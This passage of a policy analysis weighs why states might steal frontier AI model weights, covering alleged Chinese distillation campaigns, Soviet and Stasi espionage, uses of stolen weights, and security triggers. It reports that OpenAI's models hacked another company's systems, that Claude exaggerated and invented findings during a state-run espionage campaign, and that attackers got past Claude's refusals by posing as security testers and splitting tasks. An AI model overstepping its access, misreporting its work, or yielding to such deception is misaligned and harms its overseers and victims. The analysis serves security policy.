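Anthropic gave some of its reasons for blaming the first three companies. It said it had traced request metadata to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

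These are commercial priorities. Businesses pay for models that write software and complete long tasks, and a developer preparing its own product would want to copy the newest version on the market. DeepSeek also had a more political target, having Claude produce acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably used these to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Such training serves the Chinese state, but a company that must comply with Chinese censorship would want it anyway.

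The numbers come from Anthropic alone. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reproduces them and labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The count of exchanges may include some that weren't used for copying, because the services that resell access to Claude mix distillation with other customers' requests, and NSA, CISA and FBI found that MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding tool for its own programming. The count also leaves out any campaigns Anthropic didn't detect.

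A large distillation campaign is hard to detect because each account's activity can look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, made through 25,000 accounts over 45 days, average about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for many accounts that repeatedly ask for the same narrow ability. A weapons program that needed answers to a few hundred technical questions wouldn't create that pattern, so a search for distillation would probably miss it.

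OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. It did so in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. OpenAI first suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek might be doing this.

### What the US government has alleged

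The White House took up the accusation in April 2026, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running industrial-scale campaigns, in a memo reported by PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his claim that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking techniques. But "based in China" doesn't establish who directed the entities, and The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* notes that Kratsios didn't name any Chinese models.

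The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI was much more specific. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also listed the models involved and many of the abilities copied. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), these included legal work, professional writing and question answering for DeepSeek, mathematics and software engineering for Moonshot, customer service dialogue and image creation for Alibaba, coding and agentic functions for StepFun, and step-by-step reasoning for Z.AI.

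Some of the dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and a somewhat longer period. Several developers reported similar activity, so the conflict does not undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about details whose evidence remains secret.

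China denies the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the agencies' claims and described them as an intentional attack on Chinese AI, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

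The American agencies wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. Anthropic apparently went further in its June letter. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that the company alleged that the Chinese government was complicit. The agencies' claim is the safer one to rely on, because they had access to intelligence that Anthropic presumably lacked and still chose weaker wording three months later.

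Competition alone can lead a company to distill a rival's model, without instructions from a government. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI has noted that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its outputs to train models at xAI, his American AI company. The Chinese campaigns differ in their alleged scale, their alleged use of deception to evade a ban on access, and the possibility that the copied abilities will reach the state. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that those abilities could flow to China's military and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, a policy that aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces.

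### Why distillation is a poor guide to theft

Distillation costs little compared with stealing weights. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges had cost five cents (an invented figure), they would have cost about $1.4 million altogether. A state's OC4 operation to steal weights can cost up to $10 million and may still fail. The risk of punishment for distillation has also been low. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, describes distillation as a way to improve weaker models "on the cheap" and doubts that the American plan to counter it will frighten Chinese developers.

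In the motive test, distillation has a low cost C and a high chance of success p, so it is worthwhile even for a modest prize. The campaigns show that commercial abilities are worth more to Chinese companies than the small cost of distilling them, but not whether they are worth enough to clear the much larger hurdle for stealing weights.

Distillation may also provide less than its scale suggests. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. It estimates that the American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that American companies and agencies have described in detail, and the lead grew while several of those campaigns were under way. Undetected distillation could have started earlier, but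 SCSP also credits Chinese developers with real engineering progress and warns that the scores can't show how much each contributed.

Another reason the list of copied abilities is weak evidence about weapons is that Anthropic filters advanced biology requests on its stronger models. A company that sent millions of such requests would have received mostly refusals. Biology may be missing from the list because the companies had no interest in it, or because they knew they couldn't get it this way. State-supported laboratories have separately sought help with biology from American models, in far smaller volumes and through the same kind of resellers.

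### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets is the clearest case of a state stealing to build weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory as part of a British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet nuclear device, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American one.

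The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, so espionage probably saved it two or three years. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Their effort in the 1940s resembled a moderately resourced program, with excellent physicists and an intelligence service able to reach the secrets they needed.

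The Soviet Union needed foreign weapons knowledge, was able to steal it, and gave the work the highest priority. It is a counterexample to the view that the states best at stealing have little to learn about weapons. A state today with a serious gap in its weapons program and a first-rate intelligence service might well give the same priority to stealing a sufficiently useful model.

But Los Alamos had little to steal except work on the bomb. If that work had been no help with weapons, Soviet intelligence would have had almost no reason to place or recruit anyone there, so the motive test is easy to answer in this case. A frontier model has many other abilities, and we can't tell from the Soviet case which of them would have interested Stalin most. Soviet intelligence also stole widely outside the bomb project. The network run by Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer, passed on information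 about military electronics and jet aircraft as well as some nuclear secrets.

The public learned about much of this late. Fuchs confessed in early 1950, after American codebreakers had found traces of him in Soviet messages. Hall's role became widely known only in 1995, when the American government released decoded messages. The work of George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent inside the American nuclear program, became public in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous award. Someone judging Soviet motives in 1948 from the spies exposed by then would have missed the most important spies.

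### East German industrial espionage

East Germany left an unusually complete record of theft for economic gain. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants supplied, and much of the database survived the state's collapse. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, uses the database to study the flow of information from 1970 to 1989.

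They assigned the pieces of information to industrial sectors according to the subjects recorded in the database. They then compared West and East Germany's total factor productivity in each sector. Total factor productivity is the part of output not explained by the amounts of labor and capital, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technology and efficiency. If espionage helped, the gap between the two countries should have narrowed more in sectors where East Germany had received more stolen information.

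Glitz and Meyersson estimated that, without industrial espionage, the average productivity gap between East and West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit, and sectors already close to the West German level gained the most.

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, so sectors that received more information might have differed from others in ways that also affected their productivity. Glitz and Meyersson tested several alternative explanations, including other channels of technology transfer, and still found a benefit. They measured industrial productivity, so their results don't show how much military power East Germany gained.

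East Germany shows that a state can run a large espionage program for decades for economic gain alone. Two decades of spying narrowed its productivity gap, but it was still far behind when it collapsed in 1989 and 1990. The finding about sectors close to the frontier also fits AI, since a state with skilled developers and enough chips should gain more from a stolen model than one without them.

### Inferring motive from known cases

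The known recent cases fit general strategic value better than weapons programs. Ding took computing technology, and the Chinese companies copied abilities that they could sell. But these cases are a biased sample of all thefts, because thefts for weapons probably stay hidden more often than thefts for products.

A company that steals to make a product eventually has to release it, and rivals can then examine it for signs of copying. The victim also has reasons to complain publicly. Anthropic used the distillation campaigns to argue for tighter controls on advanced chips and, in its letter to the senators, for penalties against the companies responsible. A weapons program has no commercial product for rivals to examine. If it works on biological weapons, exposure would also reveal a treaty violation, so its government has a strong reason to tell very few people about the theft. The victim's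 government might discover the theft and keep it secret to protect its sources.

Suppose states and their companies had committed ten thefts for commercial use and ten for weapons programs. If half of the commercial thefts became public but only one in twenty of the weapons thefts did, the public record would contain, on average, 5 commercial thefts and 0.5 weapons thefts. Commercial thefts would make up about 91 percent of known cases, even though the two motives were equally common. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in the chance of exposure distorts the record in the same way.

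The absence of confirmed weight theft is also stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If each of n thefts independently has a chance q of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − q)^n.

| Number of thefts | No public case, if each has a 50 percent chance of exposure | No public case, if each has a 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 | 3 percent | 77 percent |
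| 10 | 0.1 percent | 60 percent |

The lack of public cases makes it unlikely that companies have repeatedly stolen frontier weights for products that everyone can see. But it is weak evidence against a few well-hidden thefts by intelligence services, which would try to keep a theft secret whether they wanted the model for weapons or for general strategic uses such as hacking and analyzing intelligence. Theft for weapons is probably the least likely to surface, since hacking with a stolen model at least leaves traces on the victims' networks. Still, agencies do sometimes uncover and publicize theft for weapons, as they did with the North Korean hackers who stole nuclear and defense information.

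None of this is evidence that states have stolen models for weapons. The public record would look the same whether a theft was hidden or never happened, so the missing evidence is no reason to be more confident in either motive.

Companies and states also want different things. Alibaba's choice of abilities is good evidence about its customers but weak evidence about the Chinese military's priorities, even if the military later uses Alibaba's models. Ding's plans are likewise better evidence of what he thought investors and local officials would pay for than of what China's intelligence services target. These cases support one part of S, the economic and research value of advanced AI, but they provide almost no measure of S's other parts or of W.

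Better defenses against distillation could give a state that has so far left copying to its companies a reason to try stealing model weights itself. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, so that a model trained on the answers gains less. If that works, Chinese companies will lose a cheap source of abilities, and stolen weights will be worth more.

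## What a state could do with stolen weights

S, the value of a stolen model apart from weapons uplift, is easier to judge one use at a time. It includes only what the weights would add beyond the models a state can already use, so some uses are worth much less than they first appear.

### Cyber operations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability partly on simulated company networks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

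In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The targets a state wants most are usually better defended, but the state's own hackers could do the hardest parts and leave the rest to the model.

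Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group broke into a handful of the targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

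If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though checking the model's results would reduce that gain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts considered the group's tools unsophisticated but thought the coordination and volume of the attacks were new. The AI-assisted campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. For a state that already has excellent hackers, a model like this mainly saves labor.

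The campaign is good evidence that states want frontier models for hacking. But the group used the model through ordinary accounts, so stealing the weights would have to give a state something that account access doesn't.

### A private copy compared with an account

Using Claude through accounts had serious drawbacks for the group. The operators had to deceive Claude by posing as employees of security firms testing defenses, and they broke the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. If the group had run stolen weights on its own machines, it could have removed the model's refusals, and Anthropic would have had no activity to detect. The victims' security staff could still have noticed the intrusions, but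 Anthropic could not have warned them.

A government can also cut off access to accounts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Nobody can switch off a stolen copy this way, so even a friendly state has some reason to want one.

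Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, offer the same privacy and permanence without a theft. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

| | Account with an American developer | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier weights |
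|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Current frontier, limited by filters | About four to seven months behind | Frontier at the time of the theft |
| Can the developer see the requests? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the user remove the refusals? | Only by deceiving the model, and unreliably | Yes | Yes |
| Can the developer cut off access? | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of obtaining it | Low | None | High, with a risk of retaliation |

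An attacker would therefore steal weights to get both frontier ability and privacy. A few months' difference in ability can matter a great deal. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A state that stole one of those closed models would have had a much better chance of completing an attack like this than one using Kimi K3.

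For easier work, free open-weight models may be enough. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the AI research organization Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 study of one such model, GLM-5.3. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A state can get that ability without stealing anything. Stolen weights would add most in long operations that free models usually fail to finish.

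### Military and intelligence work

Intelligence services often collect more material than their analysts can read. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude searched the stolen data and sorted the valuable intelligence it found, and people reviewed the results only before the final step. A service that has taken huge amounts of data from telephone companies could use a model in the same way. The service would need a private model, though not necessarily a frontier one, because it could hardly send the data to an American developer, who would see what had been stolen.

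Armed forces already use frontier models or have arranged to do so. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for US national security agencies, intended for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. A month later, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. Their tool, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions.

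ChatBIT is evidence that military researchers want models they can run and modify themselves. It is weaker evidence that they would steal one, since they used a small model that was more than a year old when they described the work. China's armed forces can now choose among much better domestic models. A stolen model a few months ahead of those would add little for translating intercepted messages or summarizing reports, but it could add more in difficult engineering. The groups that used Claude to write rocket guidance software and an anti-torpedo proposal worked through accounts, and stolen weights would have let them do the same work in secret.

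A frontier model is also much too large to run on most weapons. A drone needs a small model that runs quickly on a small chip, so a stolen frontier model would mainly help engineers write the drone's software.

A state could use stolen weights to study a rival's system. If the American armed forces rely on a particular model, an adversary with the same weights can test it without the developer noticing and look for inputs that mislead it. A domestic model would be a poor substitute, even if it were just as capable. This may be the most distinctively military reason to steal weights, but no government has publicly described such a case. The gain would depend on how closely the stolen weights matched the version in military use, which might have been trained differently or updated later.

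The possibility of a hidden backdoor would also make a stolen model less useful for some military work. It is a serious problem when commanders have minutes to act on the model's advice, but a small one when an analyst can check the model's summary against the original document.

### Economic gain

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal list of possible motives, Dave Banerjee argues that a state would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. A country such as Russia has too few chips and could not match OpenAI's prices, because a large provider can spread its costs over many more customers. An unreleased model might be an exception if it were better value than anything on sale. But Banerjee expects that the developer would then release its own best model at a lower price, although he admits that corporate bureaucracy might delay the release.

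Public sales would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. If a foreign AI service gave that response, the developer would know where the model came from.

This argument applies to competition for paying customers, but a government can benefit without selling anything. It could give a stolen model to its ministries, state-owned companies and research institutes, and gain from their higher productivity. In countries where American developers don't offer their services, the government would not have to match their prices either. But the stolen model would have to do better than the free models these institutions could run on the same chips.

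Suppose a state has enough chips to serve 500,000 skilled workers, each producing $40,000 of output a year. With the stolen model, they produce 2 percent more than they would with the best free one. The gain is 500,000 × $40,000 × 0.02 = $400 million a year. If a free model matches the stolen one after four months, the total gain is about $133 million.

These figures are invented, but even the smaller total is well above $10 million, RAND's upper cost for an OC4 operation. The economic value could cover the direct cost of a theft many times over, but it is less clear whether it could justify the risk of retaliation. That risk grows with the number of users, because half a million workers could not keep the theft secret and the model might reveal its origin by responding to the developer's phrase. A state could hide the origin better by using the stolen model to train a domestic one, but Chinese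 companies already get part of that benefit by distilling models through accounts.

A stolen model may earn little at home too. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI policy, says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because the Chinese companies give away their best models.

A thief could also sell the weights themselves. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more, though he doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only months behind. The buyer also could not be sure that the seller hadn't sold copies to others. Selling weights would suit a state with skilled hackers and few chips, such as North Korea. But its hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit without having to find a government buyer.

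### AI research

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be especially valuable if it greatly speeds up AI research. Other states can't download an equivalent, buy access or copy its abilities through distillation. His example is a future model that makes research five times faster, which might let a lagging country overtake the leader.

He sees less reason to steal an unreleased model that does not help with research. He probably underestimates its use in cyber operations. Software companies can use a released model to find and fix flaws, but until they have access, an attacker with a stolen copy could find those flaws first.

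Models have become much better at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study, but it is a necessary part of research.

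In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of AI's role in its own work. It counts AI as "leading" a task if the AI can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company based its measurements of Claude's role on internal records, including Slack messages.

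These shares do not measure how much faster research has become. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the true figure could be higher. Suppose the work it leads goes five times as fast, a further 64 percent goes one and a half times as fast, and the remaining 10 percent goes no faster. The total time falls to 0.26/5 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.58 of the original, a speed-up of about 1.7. The speed-ups assumed for each share are invented, and the calculation treats shares of work as shares of time.

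When one step of research speeds up, the slower steps also limit the overall gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the main constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration from its newest model. A model that made research five times as fast would be extremely valuable to a state that stole it, but none of this evidence shows that such a model exists.

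A smaller speed-up could still be valuable. If research goes 1.5 times as fast for six months, it produces nine months of progress at the old pace, or three extra months. In general, a speed-up of s over t months adds (s − 1) × t months of progress. The thief may gain less than this because it needs chips to run the model and could have had some help from free models anyway.

| Invented case | Speed with the stolen model | Speed without it | Extra progress in six months |
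|---|---|---|---|
| Enough chips, no other AI help | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3 months |
| Running the model takes a fifth of the research chips | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 months |
| Enough chips, but a free model already helps | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 months |

If progress is proportional to the chips left for experiments, as in the middle case, the speed is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The speed-up would disappear if running the model took a third of the chips (1.5 × 2/3 = 1).

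Even three extra months of progress might not help the thief catch up, because the developer can use the same model. Suppose the thief starts six months behind and both sides work 1.5 times as fast. After six months, each has made nine months of progress, and the gap is still six months. Without the theft, it would have grown to nine. To overtake the leader, the thief would need another advantage, or the leader would have to slow down. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems. A rival that kept working with a stolen copy during such a pause could gain ground.

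### Chips and the short life of a lead

The need for chips limits some uses much more than others. AISI calculated that a long attempt at its network attack with two of Anthropic's older models cost about $85 at the developer's prices, so a thousand would cost $85,000. A thief might pay more to run a stolen model on its own equipment, but even a poor state could afford many attacks. Serving half a million workers or running tens of thousands of research agents would take far more computing power.

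80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies partly make up for this by renting advanced chips in other countries, particularly Malaysia and Singapore. But if a state ran stolen weights in a foreign data center, the operator or an intelligence service watching the operator might discover the theft, so the state could safely use fewer chips than its companies can.

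The advantage also shrinks as open-weight models improve. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate measure of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis that compares public tests with private ones, suggests that the gap is nearly twice as large as public tests show, so four months on those tests could mean nearly eight in practice.

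Stealing a model before its release gives the thief a longer advantage. If the theft happens three months before release and free models take four months after release to catch up, the thief has seven months before the same ability is free. If the developer never releases the model, the advantage lasts until someone else develops an equivalent.

A state that broke into an important network during its seven-month lead might keep that access for years, even after comparable models had become common. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic saw evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for continued use.

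| Use | What stolen weights add to a free model | Computing power needed | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Better results in long or difficult attacks | Low to moderate | Possibly years, if intruders keep their access |
| Intelligence analysis | Modest gains in quality | Moderate to high | Until free models catch up |
| Studying a rival's military model | Something no other model provides | Low | Until the rival changes its model |
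| Domestic economic use | Modest productivity gains | High | Until free models catch up |
| AI research | Possibly months of progress | Very high | Depends on how fast rivals advance |

The entries are rough judgments. A single state could benefit from every use in the table, but it could not get the full value of all of them at once, because the economic and research uses would compete for the same chips. The evidence is strongest for cyber operations, which also need relatively few chips. AI research could be worth far more, but its value depends on future models and on computing power that most states don't have.

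### Whether methods are a better target

A state that wants to develop better AI may gain more from a developer's methods than from its weights, since it can apply those methods to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods roughly triple what a developer can achieve with the same computing power each year.

If China stole a year's worth of such methods that its own developers did not have, its chips would do the work of three times as many, and the effective American advantage in computing power would fall from 16 times to about 5. This estimate is generous, since Chinese developers discover many methods themselves and read about others in published research. It also assumes that American developers gain nothing new in the meantime. Stolen weights, by contrast, would make China's chips more effective at training new models only through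 the help the model gave its researchers.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a limited number of secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Some of the most valuable are simple enough to explain in a conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human intelligence, which includes bribing employees and drawing information out of them. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. In the motive test, stealing a method can have a higher chance of success p and a lower cost C than stealing weights.

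A state that cannot apply a stolen method could still sell it to one that can. But some methods give an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers them or finds something better, while others may stay valuable for years. A thief may not know which kind it has, whereas it can test a stolen model within hours.

In a long AI race, China would probably gain more from stealing training methods than weights. North Korea would gain more from the weights of a finished model, which it could use for hacking. Russia falls somewhere between the two, but weights would also be more useful to it than training methods because its computing power is limited.

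A state may be able to steal both the weights and the developer's methods. Banerjee points out that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the methods. The weights could reveal more methods if the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them. A reader of his post doubts that current models are trained on such documents. If developers start training models on records of their own research, the weights would become a better source of methods, and a state would have less reason to choose between the two.

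## Which capability should trigger protection against states

A weapons threshold triggers protection against states in time only if models reach it before states have other good reasons to steal them. In 2026, the other reasons seem to have come first. On September 1, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, the higher of its two capability levels, in cybersecurity. That same month, Anthropic still placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

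### OpenAI's response to a Critical model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

As with biology, OpenAI had written security controls only for High and had promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified further controls. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the framework lacked a response to Critical. The High controls include layered defenses, strict access limits, constant monitoring and outside audits, but OpenAI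 did not say which class of attacker they should stop.

OpenAI gave its first public warning on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of model weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

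Further tests settled the question. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. By the time OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, the company was also encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

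Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI could argue that its new requirements supplied the missing security standard for Critical capability. But it did not publish a general standard, so outsiders can't tell which attackers the new protection should stop.

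In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named two dangers its safeguards had to cover: people misusing the model and the model acting without authorization. It did not list theft of the weights. Encryption helps prevent theft, but many of the other safeguards would not work on a stolen copy.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The same article gives reasons to doubt that this amounts to state-level security. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI says it does not keep weights there, but three people still got well inside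 the company, and SL4 has to stop operations with about 100 specialists. In October, a start-up claimed to have reached Slack channels where Anthropic staff discussed sensitive details of the company's models.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, it was still working on rules for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing large training runs. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models look for ways out. On November 5, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches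 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. When it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, it had apparently still not issued a new version of the framework.

Most of this work is meant to keep models contained and prevent misuse. Some of it, such as cutting training systems off from the internet, should also make theft harder, but the work is not evidence that OpenAI can withstand a state's attempt to steal its models.

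### How late a weapons trigger would be

The September findings come from two companies that tested different models against different scales. One model crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and another fell short of CB-2, but the two thresholds are not equivalent, so these results do not prove that hacking ability always comes before weapons uplift.

But comparisons within each company also suggest that models become dangerous in hacking before biology. OpenAI's announcements about Astra reported a Critical rating only in cybersecurity, so the model seems to have reached that level on OpenAI's scale in hacking first. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated takeover of a company network in April, and five months later Anthropic still judged a newer model to be below CB-2. A developer that waited for CB-2 before adding protection against states would have left a model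 with obvious value to foreign hackers without that protection for at least those five months.

How early a weapons trigger comes depends on where a developer sets the threshold. Anthropic began applying the safeguards for its lower weapons threshold in May 2025. A trigger for state-level security at that threshold would have come more than a year before Astra. A developer that wanted an early trigger could therefore use the lower threshold, but it would need a different justification, because that threshold concerns amateurs and is little guide to what a state would gain.

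The Critical level also only approximately marks when states begin to want a model. A Chinese state-sponsored group was already using Claude for hacking in September 2025, through ordinary accounts. But models at the Critical level have obvious uses for an intelligence service. According to CNA, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped its researchers develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. A state could use a stolen copy to look for such flaws before anyone fixed them.

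A trigger set at the right capability still comes too late if the security takes longer to build than the warning allows. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical about seven months later. With the same gap, a developer that needed a hypothetical 18 months to reach SL4 would finish about 11 months after its first Critical model if it started at High, and 18 months after if it started at Critical.

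### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it mainly tracks | How well a developer can measure it | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Harm, and the motive of states with partial programs | Poorly | Late if set at novel weapons, early if set at help for amateurs |
| Cyber capability | Motive, attackers' capacity and some harm | Fairly well | Close to when states want the model, but possibly too late to build security |
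| AI research capability | Motive of states with many chips, and future harm | Fairly well for single tasks, poorly for overall acceleration | Late |
| Training compute | Motive, roughly | Very well, even before training | Early for most models, but misses small specialized ones |
| Lead over rivals | Motive | Poorly | Early for the leader, perhaps never for others |

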